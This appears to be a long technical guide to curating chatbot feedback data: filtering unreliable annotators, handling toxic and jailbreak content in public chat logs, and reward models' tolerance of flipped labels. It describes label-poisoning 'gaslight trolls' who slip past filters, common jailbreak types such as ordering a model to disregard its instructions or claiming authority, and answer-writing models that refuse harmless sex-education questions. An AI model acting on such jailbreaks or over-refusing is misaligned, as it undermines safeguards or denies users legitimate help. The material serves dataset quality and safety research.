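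Most contributors must also be better than chance. The labels alone can't show whether most contributors are usually right or usually wrong, because the data fit equally well if every supposed true label is flipped and every person's accuracy is reversed (0.9 becomes 0.1). *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* warns that training can learn the reverse of the intended goal if consistently contrary annotators outnumber reliable ones.

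*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this kind of estimation to preference labels and gives the more reliable labels more weight in training. The method assumes that each pair of replies has one true preference. That is reasonable when one reply says to boil an egg for seven minutes and the other says three hours, but much less so when the choice is between a long and a short reply about necklaces. The method also needs several people to judge the same items, so it can't work on compar:IA, where normally only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the replies.

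### Repeating a question to the same person

When each comparison has only one judge, a project can have an expert check a sample of each person's votes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many checks it would take to identify annotators who sometimes click at random. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, it would take between 100 and 500 checks per person, because most of the comparisons were so close that careful people could reasonably choose either answer.

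They propose showing people some of the same items twice instead. If a person treats a share $c$ of items carefully and clicks at random on the rest, the chance of getting the same answer twice is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c\,(1-d)}{2}$$

where $d$ measures how unstable careful answers are, from 0 (always the same) to 1 (random). If $d$ is 0.1, a fully careful person repeats 95% of their choices and someone who is careful on 80% of items repeats 86%. About 60 repeated items would be enough to tell them apart fairly well.

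But careful answers may be much less stable than that. In the small experiment where ten people compared answers to their own questions, they repeated only 68% of their choices three days later. If they were all fully careful, $d$ was 0.64, and someone careful on 80% of items would repeat about 64% of their choices. Distinguishing 64% from 68% would take more than 600 repeated items per person.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even at the 8% rate, someone would have to label nearly 190 items to reach 15 repeats, which rules out most volunteers. Repetition also misses a saboteur who always picks the worse answer, since that person is consistent. The site should swap the positions of the two answers the second time, or someone who always clicks on the left will look consistent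 too.

### The SafetyMix filters, step by step

A model's predictions can replace a second judge. Ju and colleagues tested this on SafetyMix, where simulated helpers and trolls mark chat messages as safe or unsafe. Each training set had about 200 messages, with about ten from each contributor.

All the filters start with cross-validation. The researchers split the training data into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one of them, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this until every message had a prediction from a classifier that had not trained on it. Otherwise, a classifier could learn a troll's wrong label and then predict that same label.

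They compared four ways of using the predictions:

- **By example:** remove every message whose label disagrees with the prediction.
- **By user:** calculate how often each contributor disagrees with the predictions, and remove everything from those above a threshold.
- **User plus example:** remove the contributors above the threshold, then remove individual labels that disagree with the predictions from everyone else.
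- **Soft user score:** score each message partly by its own label and partly by the same person's other labels, and remove messages with low scores.

The formula for the soft score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, g$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the contributor's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over that person's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose two people each submit a message with an $f$ of 0.6. One has an average of 0.9 on other messages and the other has 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, their messages score 0.75 and 0.40, so a cut-off of 0.5 keeps one and removes the other. (Anyone using the method should note that the formula ignores the user's record when $\alpha$ is 1, although the paper gives the value as 0.)

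The table shows the final classifier's error when half the contributors were trolls of the given type. Perfect removal uses the researchers' own record of the bad labels.

| Method | No trolls | Troll | Master troll | Lazy troll | Safe troll | Unsafe troll | Gaslight troll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| By example | 5% | 19% | 18% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
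| By user | 6% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| User plus example | 5% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft user score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, removing both users and examples reduced the error from 31% to 12%, not far from the 8% achieved by perfect removal. Removing only users did worse than removing only examples. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the loss of good data, because these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly. Removing only users also keeps every wrong label from a troll who stays below the threshold.

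Filtering removed many correct labels even when it reduced the error. With ordinary trolls, about 80 of the 200 labels were wrong. The combined filter found 83% of the wrong labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were wrong. It therefore removed roughly 66 wrong labels and 57 correct ones, leaving 77 messages, about 14 of them wrongly labelled. The share of wrong labels fell from 40% to about 18%, but the project lost nearly half of its correct labels. When there were no trolls, the same filter raised the error from 4% to 5%.

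Ju and colleagues also tried the soft score on their sample of human messages from BlenderBot 3's public deployment. These messages had no user labels, so the researchers scored the messages with an existing safety classifier instead. For various values of $\alpha$, considering the sender's other messages identified poor messages better than judging each message alone. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if people who send one bad message tend to send more.

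### Why gaslight trolls get through

Every filter in the table made the classifier worse when the trolls were gaslight trolls, who mark difficult unsafe messages as safe. Ju and colleagues also tried a noise-tolerant training method that removes no data, but its error was 21%, the same as with ordinary training.

The filters rely on a classifier trained on the same data they filter. Helpers in this test submit only ordinary messages, so every difficult unsafe message in the training set has the wrong label. The classifier therefore tends to predict "safe" for these messages, matching the trolls' labels. Removal by example found only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of what it removed was honest data. Judging all of a user's messages together doesn't help much when the classifier's predictions match most of that user's labels.

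One result doesn't fit this explanation. Removal by user found 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and removed no honest ones, yet its 38% error was the highest in the table. Ju and colleagues do not explain this, so the exact size of the harm is uncertain.

A project can reduce the problem by having trusted people label some difficult messages and adding these to the classifier's training data. This gives the filter some correct examples of the kind of message gaslight trolls exploit. A few gold questions about obvious insults would not have the same effect.

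### Filtering real thumbs ratings

In 2023, Xu and colleagues filtered real feedback by user, removing all the feedback from anyone who disagreed too often with cross-validated predictions. They had 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to BlenderBot 3's messages, and used 84% of them to train a reward model that classifies messages as good or bad. They also had 22,928 judgments from paid workers.

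| Training data | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw thumbs | 80.7% |
| Filtered thumbs | 82.0% |
| Paid annotations | 88.8% |
| Paid annotations and filtered thumbs | 89.2% |

Filtering gained 1.3 percentage points, much less than switching to paid annotations. The test used only messages on which three annotators agreed, so these figures apply to fairly clear cases. They also probably favour the paid data, because the same kind of worker labelled the test messages. If those messages came from the 8% of paid annotations set aside for testing, there were at most about 1,800. Each score would then have a margin of error of nearly two points, so the gain from filtering is uncertain and the last 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

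The researchers also varied the number of paid annotations, with and without the users' thumbs. These scores come from their validation data.

| Paid annotations | Without thumbs | With thumbs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.7% |
| 1,931 | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| 3,862 | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| 7,724 | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 19,312 | 88.8% | 88.9% |

Fewer than 2,000 paid annotations gave better results than about 79,000 thumbs-up/down ratings. Adding the ratings to the paid annotations improved results by 1 to 1.5 points when paid annotations were scarce, but by almost nothing once there were more than about 7,000. A volunteer project with a small budget would probably gain more from a couple of thousand careful labels than from a better filter, and it could also use those labels to check the filter.

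Adding the filtered thumbs also lowered the reward model's accuracy at telling safe messages from unsafe ones, from 90.4% with paid annotations alone to 87.6% with both. A project that checks only overall accuracy would miss this drop.

Xu and colleagues had more success training a reward model on the thumbs and using it to relabel all of the bot's messages. They trained a smaller version of the chatbot on each set of labels and measured how much its replies overlapped with reference replies from members of their lab. The overlap score was 16.5 for the original model, 15.2 after training directly on users' thumbs, and 16.8 after training on the reward model's labels. These differences are small, but a reward model averages over many users, which can cancel some individual mistakes, and it labels the roughly 95% of messages that nobody rated.

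### Honest people whom filters remove

A filter based on agreement can remove more people with unusual taste than spammers. In a hypothetical project, 100 voters each judge 20 pairs. Eighty share the majority's taste and go against the consensus 15% of the time. Fifteen prefer shorter answers and go against it 40% of the time, and five click at random. If the project removes everyone who disagrees with the consensus at least eight times, it will lose about nine of the 15 people who prefer shorter answers, four of the five random clickers and almost nobody from the majority, so about two-thirds of the people it removes will be honest.

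Fleisig and colleagues tested three common filters on fairly subjective tasks and found that the filters tended to remove people who held minority opinions but were not spammers. The filters worked best when they removed only a small percentage of annotators. A project should therefore set the threshold to remove only extreme cases, even though some spammers will remain.

Filtering by consistency can also change the overall verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues examined the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering made the verdicts stricter.

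The consistency filter used by Ghafouri and colleagues could be removing careful annotators along with careless ones. For each annotator, they divided the variation in ratings among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation among randomly chosen prompts. Someone who rates a request for prevention advice as harmless and a request for methods as dangerous will look less consistent than someone who rates everything about self-harm as dangerous, even though the first person may be reading more carefully.

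In a separate simulation with five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when Ghafouri and colleagues used only the more consistent half of the annotators instead of the full group, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no clear gap between good and bad annotators, and traits such as age, education and politics explained very little of it. They did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

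Before removing anyone, a project can compare the average ratings of the people it would keep with those of the people it would drop. If the averages differ a lot, as they did here, the filter is changing the values in the data as well as the amount of noise. Giving doubtful contributors less weight reduces this effect while still counting their ratings. It is safer to remove only people with evidence against them that is unrelated to taste, such as votes cast too fast to read the answers or failures on clear gold questions.

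### Using a language model as the filter

A project could also discard votes that disagree with a large language model's judgment of each pair. This takes little effort and works even for someone who has voted only once. But a study of user feedback by Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such a judge often fails on the cases where human judgment adds the most.

Researchers inserted errors into good answers to difficult questions, such as swapping a cause and its effect. A smaller and a larger model then each tried to improve the answers, once with feedback explaining the error and once without. In the cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the error, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged which version was better. It chose the corrected answer in 80.9% of the smaller model's cases but only 54.6% of the larger model's. A filter based on this judge would have flagged a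 correct vote in 45% of the larger model's cases.

On real conversations, the judge preferred the version that addressed the user's complaint in only 54% of cases from the smaller model and 34% from the larger. These figures are less reliable because a language model decided whether each version had addressed the complaint. Its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's on the real conversations (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on the artificial errors.

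When judging the smaller model's answers, the larger model was right 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error without help, but 72.2% of the time on questions where it needed feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a bias towards style changes over content corrections. A filter like this would tend to discard votes from people who noticed an error the model missed, and keep votes for well-formatted wrong answers.

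Language models are much better at easier comparisons. When shown an original answer beside the same answer with an inserted error, the judge preferred the original at least 96% of the time. A model could probably also find unrelated replies, pasted text and obvious nonsense quite well. For close preference votes, it makes more sense to have a person read the votes the model disagrees with. The project should first test the model on a few hundred votes that experts have checked, and count how many correct votes it would have thrown away.

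## Toxic, sexual and jailbreak content in shared chatbot conversations

Public collections of chatbot conversations include sexual stories, insults and attempts to make the model break its rules. Published figures for how much is flagged range from under 2% of messages to a third of conversations. Most of this text probably comes from people using or testing a chatbot without thinking about training data. Developers who want to train on the logs still have to decide what to do with this text, mainly because an assistant learns to imitate the replies it is trained on.

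### The main collections

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations with 25 models, held between April and August 2023 on Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site. The sites were free and required no registration, but visitors had to accept terms that let the organisers publish their chats. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran every message through OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. They released the flagged conversations with these labels so that researchers could study them.

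The 2024 version of WildChat, whose users explicitly consented to publication, has about a million conversations. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, the enlarged version, WildChat-4.8M, started with about 4.8 million, but toxicity filtering removed about a third of them, leaving 3.2 million in the public release.

ShareGPT was a browser extension that let people publish their ChatGPT conversations as links. It collected over 400,000 conversations, and about 90,000 of them became a public dataset, *ShareGPT90K*. According to its card, they were scraped through the site's API before it shut down. The users chose to share their chats, but many probably did not expect anyone to train a model on them.

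ShareLM combines existing datasets, including WildChat, with conversations donated through its own extension, and held over 2.3 million conversations in 2024. Donors accept terms of use, can pause the recording, and have 24 hours to delete a conversation before it uploads. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't report a toxicity rate, and the ShareGPT90K card doesn't include one either. A low rate among ShareLM's donated chats would be hard to interpret because donors can delete embarrassing conversations.

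Two newer collections gather links that people have posted publicly. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched web archives for such links and found 142,808 conversations with five commercial chatbots, the latest from October 2025. *sharetrawl* extends that work to 244,484 conversations on nine services, according to its card, last updated in September 2026. Both rely on people's decision to make a link public, without separate consent to research.

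| Collection | Share flagged | Detector | What happened to flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.4% of conversations | OpenAI moderation | Released with labels |
| WildChat (2024) | 6.05% of user messages, 5.18% of replies | OpenAI moderation | Labelled; access to the dataset required accepting terms |
| WildChat-4.8M | About a third of conversations | Toxicity filter | Removed from the public release |
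| ShareChat | 2.9% of user messages, 3.2% of replies | OpenAI moderation | Released |
| sharetrawl | 6.15% of conversations | Two language models | Released to approved applicants |

The percentages for the 2024 version of WildChat are the ones that Yan and colleagues quote from its paper.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Toxicity detectors can give very different results on the same text. In sharetrawl's tests on 1,985,426 messages, Detoxify flagged 1.69% and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 4.80%. The flagged share also depends on the threshold. For Detoxify, sharetrawl counts a message as toxic at a score of 0.5 or more, while Yan and colleagues used 0.1, as WildChat had.

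Two detectors can also rank the same chatbots in opposite order. In ShareChat, Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies and 3.7% of Grok's, while OpenAI's service flagged 3.1% of Claude's and 6.3% of Grok's. The Claude sample is small, at 946 conversations, but reporting only one detector's results would have hidden the reversal.

The overall rates of flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M (5.4%) and sharetrawl (6.15%) are close only by coincidence, because the flagged content differs. Sexual material appears in 62% of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but in only 13% of those in sharetrawl. The language models that flagged conversations in sharetrawl also checked for misinformation, and detected it in 84% of the conversations they flagged.

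The rate also depends on whether researchers count messages or conversations. If a detector flags 1% of messages at random, it will flag at least one message in 2% of two-message conversations and almost 10% of ten-message ones. In practice, flagged messages tend to occur in the same conversations, so the difference is smaller. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. At least one of their two detectors flagged 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations. Other rates come from human raters instead of detectors. For example, raters judged a tenth of messages to BlenderBot 3 inappropriate.

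A few heavy users can change any of these rates. Suppose most of a site's 1,000 users send ten messages each, and a detector flags 1% of those messages. Ten other users send 100 messages each, mostly requests for the same few sexual stories, and the detector flags half.

| | Users | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 990 | 9,900 | 99 |
| Heavy users | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,900 | 599 |

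In this example, 1% of users send 83% of the flagged messages, which raises the share of all messages that are flagged from 1% to 5.5%. If their 500 flagged messages are copies of ten templates, deleting exact repeats lowers that share to about 1%.

Use of WildChat is at least this uneven. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) treated each internet address in the public release of WildChat-4.8M as one user. It set aside 3,099 addresses that had more than 161 conversations each or appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. These were 0.17% of all addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, or 21% of the release. Some were probably shared networks, which make use look more concentrated than it is. Counting addresses can also make use look more even than it is, because *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) links conversations from different addresses that seem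 to come from one person. These figures cover only conversations that had passed the toxicity filter, so they don't show how concentrated the toxic ones were.

Scripts add to the repetition. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge late spikes in WildChat-4.8M from people who used the chatbot as a free programming interface, repeatedly sending one template for tasks such as translation. If many of the conversations that the toxicity filter removed were also repeats, the "third" is a poor measure of how many people wrote toxic messages.

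LMSYS-Chat-1M comes without user identifiers, so outsiders can't calculate each person's share of the flagged messages. But Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of the flagged user messages exactly repeated an earlier one. For jailbreaks, 6,403 flags came from 2,199 different texts, and one template accounted for 191 of them. Popular jailbreaks circulate online, so these repeats may come from many people pasting the same text.

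The share of conversations with flagged messages also varies by chatbot. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 23% of conversations with the model Vicuna-33B included a flagged user message, compared with 3% for the smaller Vicuna-13B. Vicuna-33B had 3% of all conversations but at least 13% of the flagged ones, most of them sexual. Zheng and colleagues don't explain this. Either a script or a small group of users who found that the model would write erotic stories could have produced this pattern.

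### Role-play, abuse, jailbreaks and curiosity

Zeng and colleagues compared the moderation labels in LMSYS-Chat-1M with their own list of phrases for catching hostility towards the assistant, pressure for sexual content, and jailbreaks. The two methods mostly flagged different messages. Of the 31,755 user messages that matched the phrase list, the moderation service had flagged only 10% for harassment or hate. Agreement between the two methods was 0.12, little better than chance.

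This is partly because a jailbreak may contain no offensive words, and a request for a racist joke is offensive but not aimed at the assistant. The researchers checked 223 messages that the moderation service had flagged for harassment or hate but the phrase list had missed, and found that only 8% were directed at the assistant.

They also had a language model check samples of the phrase matches. The table gives the four most common categories.

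| Category | User messages matched | Matches judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.79% | 12% |
| Aggressive demands | 0.45% | 16% |
| Pressure for sexual content | 0.45% | 73% |
| Jailbreaks | 0.43% | 82% |

Many of the false matches came from fiction, quotations and classification tasks with instructions to answer yes or no. After correcting for these errors, Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of their messages, counting jailbreaks and sexual pressure as well as insults. The correction relies mostly on one model's classifications. A researcher rechecked 107 items and usually agreed with them, but profanity was the only phrase category included. In a sample of 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, the researcher also found four that should have counted.

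**Sexual content** is the largest group. OpenAI's service flagged 3.65% of English user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M for any reason and 2.58% as sexual. Much of this is erotica and role-play, which many people write for their own enjoyment. Most of the messages that both the phrase list and the harassment labels caught were also sexual fiction full of swearing.

**Abuse** of the assistant often looks like frustration. In conversations with at least 12 user messages, matches for insults, threats and similar hostility rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. Hostile messages were also more common just after the assistant had apologised (3.2%, compared with 1.7% otherwise), perhaps because it had failed and apologised instead of giving a better answer. Hostile messages that follow repeated wrong answers are fairly useful feedback.

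**Jailbreaks** tend to come at the start of a conversation. Zeng and colleagues counted them together with aggressive demands and false claims of authority, and the combined group made up 1.14% of opening messages but only 0.53% of second messages. This is consistent with people bringing a prepared text to the conversation. Common types tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, assign it a character with no restrictions, or claim special authority to lift the rules. The requests that follow vary, but in these logs they are often for more erotica.

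Zheng and colleagues use "jailbreak attempt" much more loosely, for any conversation in which the moderation service flagged a user message, so a request for a sexual story counts as one even if it involves no trick. Their counts are useful for comparing how often models produced flagged replies, but they overstate how many people tried to get around a safeguard.

No detector specifically identifies **curious testing**. Among the messages that only the moderation service caught, the most common pattern was a template for asking the model to pretend to belong to some group and say something toxic. The sender might have been a bigot, a researcher or a bored student. Chatbot Arena invites visitors to compare models, and one way to do that is to see which one refuses an improper request.

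None of these methods can identify a person who wanted to damage a dataset. Sabotage is an unlikely explanation for most of this content, because nearly all of it has an ordinary purpose and users can add a bad reply to a shared chat log only by getting the chatbot to write one. Users sometimes do get such replies. In ShareChat, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 on every service and with both detectors.

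### Dropping the conversation

The simplest option for developers is to delete every flagged conversation. This takes almost no effort when the dataset already has labels, and it removes the most obviously unsuitable replies. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) built a collection of 11,000 health conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It first dropped the conversations labelled toxic, then used a language model to remove non-health, fictional and sexually explicit ones.

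A filter like this can easily remove questions about sexual health, which a health assistant should answer well. OpenAssistant's data contains examples of the problem. Undi95's *oasst2_toxic*, a dataset on Hugging Face, collects OpenAssistant messages that apparently scored above 0.5 for toxicity. They include a request for help with sex addiction, a student's question about finding an adoptive family for a baby, a request for a simpler explanation from someone who called themselves stupid, and a hotel guest's request for help making an angry complaint more polite.

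Deleting whole conversations also discards good refusals. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 831 conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat had a flagged user message, but only 53 had a flagged reply. In at least 778 conversations, then, the model received a sexual or abusive message and none of its replies were flagged. Some of those replies will be clumsy or needlessly stern, but a developer could pick out good ones. There is much less to save with Vicuna-33B, which had 7,083 conversations with a flagged user message and 6,721 with a flagged reply.

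It makes more sense to label user messages and chatbot replies separately and decide what to delete based on the reply. A developer can also cut a conversation off just before its first flagged message and keep what came earlier. This leaves nothing to keep if the opening message is flagged, and about 57% of the flagged user messages in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M were opening messages. Zeng and colleagues suggest checking only opening messages as an efficient way to filter training data, but this would miss the other 43%, except those in conversations whose opening message was also flagged.

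Dropping flagged conversations doesn't leave a clean dataset either. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) started from the non-toxic release of WildChat-4.8M and still had to remove conversations containing toxic strings. To remove one prolific user's chats, it deleted any conversation that mentioned the main characters of the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. Two of them are named Monika and Yuri, so the filter probably also removed some conversations about real people with those names.

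### Keeping the prompt and replacing the answer

Zheng and colleagues propose choosing good prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and having a stronger model write new answers. For flagged conversations, this keeps real users' wording of awkward, rude or risky requests, which paid writers may find hard to invent. It also discards the original replies, which a developer doesn't want the assistant to imitate.

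The researchers compared two sets of existing answers but didn't test new ones. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on 39,000 conversations that users had voted for, all with open models. The first copy scored 6.03 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, and 47.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The second scored 5.86 and 45.0%. The better answers in the first set probably helped, but that set also had different prompts and nearly twice as much text.

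When a developer replaces a chatbot's answer, the rest of the conversation no longer fits. If the original chatbot wrote an explicit scene and the user replied "make it longer", that reply makes no sense after a refusal. The developer usually has to delete everything after the new answer, including the user's reaction to the old one. Any thumbs rating or vote also becomes useless, because the user gave it to the old answer.

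The assistant will also learn to answer like whichever model writes the new answers. If that model refuses anything that mentions sex, the training set will contain thousands of examples of refusing people like the student with the adoption question, so someone should read a sample of the refusals before training. Removing repeated prompts before writing the answers is also worthwhile, because answering all 6,403 flagged jailbreaks in LMSYS-Chat-1M would mean answering many of them several times and giving popular templates far too much weight.

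### Keeping it for safety classifiers and tests

The most direct use of flagged text is to train a model to recognise similar text. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model on 1,000 flagged messages from each of five categories, 1,000 ordinary messages, and 3,000 ShareGPT conversations for variety. GPT-4 wrote explanations for the model to imitate. The researchers then tested the model on 110 messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's service had not flagged, 25 of which were harmless.

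On a measure that counts both missed violations and false alarms, the original Vicuna scored 0.35, the fine-tuned version 0.65 and GPT-4 0.71. OpenAI's updated service scored only 0.36, but this comparison is unfair because the researchers built the test from content that its predecessor had missed. The fine-tuned version's improvement over the original Vicuna is more convincing, and the fine-tuning used only about 9,000 examples.

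This choice keeps the bad replies out of the assistant's demonstrations, but it also keeps the assistant from learning directly from how people make such requests. A classifier also learns the errors in its labels. Zheng and colleagues trained theirs on the messages that OpenAI's service had flagged most strongly, which are the easy cases. A developer who wants to separate erotica from sex education needs people to label borderline messages.

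For LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers labelled a random sample of English conversations from the Vicuna demonstration site. They looked only at the first exchange in each, so the dataset can't be used to train a classifier to detect abuse that develops later in a conversation.

Developers can also use the prompts to test a finished model. Zheng and colleagues picked 50 jailbreak conversations and sent them to six models. The share that produced a flagged reply ranged from 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat to 74% for Alpaca-13B. Those models are from 2023 and the researchers had chosen strong attempts, so these rates don't apply to current assistants or typical users. Developers who test on these prompts should keep them out of the training data, or the assistant may pass only because it has seen them.

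A developer can combine the three choices. After removing repeats, they could keep good replies to flagged prompts, write new answers where the request was reasonable but the reply was bad, and put the rest in a restricted set for classifiers.

### Publishing flagged text, and what others do with it

A dataset's publisher has to weigh the value of research on harmful conversations against the risk that someone will train on them carelessly. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes the flagged conversations, but its licence prohibits redistribution. Zeng and colleagues therefore published their code and summary tables, and share the messages they labelled only with people who hold a licence for the data. This makes their labels harder to check but keeps thousands of jailbreaks and sexual messages from circulating as a ready-made file.

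*The Garden of Forking Prompts* describes a similar plan for WildChat. Anyone using its release must fetch the conversations from the official dataset and join them to the new labels. Another benefit is that once WildChat deletes a conversation at a user's request, people who later use the labels can no longer retrieve it from there.

The maintainers of sharetrawl approve each application by hand. Applicants must agree not to redistribute the data, to apply their own filters before training, and to delete any conversation that the maintainers later withdraw. An automatic screen for child-safety material runs before every release and withholds a conversation if the screening model refuses to judge it. When someone asks to have a conversation removed, the next weekly update deletes it from earlier versions too.

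These rules don't affect copies made earlier. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn ShareLM's donors that someone has very likely already saved an old version of the dataset. ShareGPT's conversations are still available long after its API closed.

OpenAssistant published its deleted and rejected messages as a separate file, under a licence that allows almost any use. This helps people who study spam, but it also made it easy for Undi95 to repackage the project's data on Hugging Face as files sorted by toxicity and spam score, with another file of deleted replies.

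Undi95 wrote that the aim was to see what counted as toxic, called the result "trash", and left it for anyone brave enough to modify it. The archived page showed no downloads in the previous month, so there is no sign that this copy did any harm. But the "cleaned" English file keeps only the text of each message, without the review results, the spam labels, or the field that shows whether a message came from the user's side or the assistant's. Someone who had only that file could not tell which messages reviewers had rejected.

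A project that wants others to study its rejected messages could publish the message identifiers and review results openly and put the text behind an application form. If it publishes the text openly too, it should at least label every record as rejected, as well as the file name. Someone who reuses the data can still remove those labels, as Undi95's cleaned file shows.

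## How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Even careful screening of contributors will leave some preference labels reversed. If the errors are random, a reward model can usually rank answers almost as well with 10% or 20% of its labels flipped, although the differences between its scores shrink considerably. Errors concentrated in one kind of comparison can do much more harm at the same overall rate.

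### The effect of random flips

Suppose every label has the same chance $e$ of ending up the wrong way round, whatever the two answers are. If people prefer the better answer with probability $p$, the recorded label can favour it in two ways. Either the person preferred it and the label survived, or the person preferred the other answer and the label flipped. The chance $q$ that the better answer wins on record is therefore

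$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

When the better answer scores 2 points higher, people choose it 88% of the time. With 10% flips, it wins 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88, or about 80%, of the recorded comparisons. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so an answer that would win most of the honest votes still wins most of the recorded ones, as long as $e$ is below one half. At 50% flips every comparison is a tie, and above that the order reverses.

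The reward model learns from the recorded votes, so the score gap it learns is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The table shows the learned gap for three sizes of true gap.

| Flip rate | True gap 0.5 | True gap 2 | True gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 1.42 | 2.14 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps the most. Even if everyone agrees that "three hours" is a terrible answer to the egg question, flipping 10% of the labels will make it win a tenth of its comparisons. No gap can then exceed $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, so a terrible answer doesn't score much lower than a mediocre one.

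These figures only approximate what a real model learns, because the flipped votes no longer fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 4. With 10% of votes flipped, the first two gaps shrink to 1.42 each, which adds up to 2.83, but the votes between A and C imply a gap of only 2.05. No single set of scores can match all three gaps, so the learned scores are a compromise between them.

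Smaller gaps between scores don't matter when a reward model is only used to pick the highest-scoring answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that this use only requires the model to put answers in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps, because halving them has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A developer can correct this by rescaling the scores.

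Rescaling can't restore the information lost to flipped labels, so for close pairs a project needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to learn the order equally well, where $e$ is the share of labels flipped. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.3 times at 30%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels for 300,000 comparisons at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. Results still followed the same scaling trend, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that the noise would average out with more comparisons.

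### Wu's experiment with flipped labels

Wu, whose annotators mostly failed to notice swapped choices, also measured how swapped labels affect a reward model. The experiment used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies. Wu flipped the labels on a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained reward models on each version of the data, using DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) three times, with different random seeds, and tested every model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

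Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the average score gap halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The second estimate is less certain because Wu tested no rates between 30% and 50%.

The smaller model's accuracy fell much more slowly, by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. With half the labels flipped, it fell by 17.4 points and the model was guessing, so its accuracy must have started at about 67%. Flipping 30% of the labels therefore removed about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

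Even with 10% of the labels flipped, the rankings changed more than the accuracy did. The smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on unaltered labels. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure, because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

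Errors in the test labels also make the drop in accuracy look smaller. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, and these errors are independent of the model's, a true drop of 1.8 points will appear as 0.9 points.

As the flip rate rose, the smaller model's scores became less decisive, but it did not learn the opposite preferences. The share of test pairs it ranked correctly by a wide margin fell from 39% to almost zero when half the labels were flipped, and the share it ranked wrongly by a wide margin did not grow.

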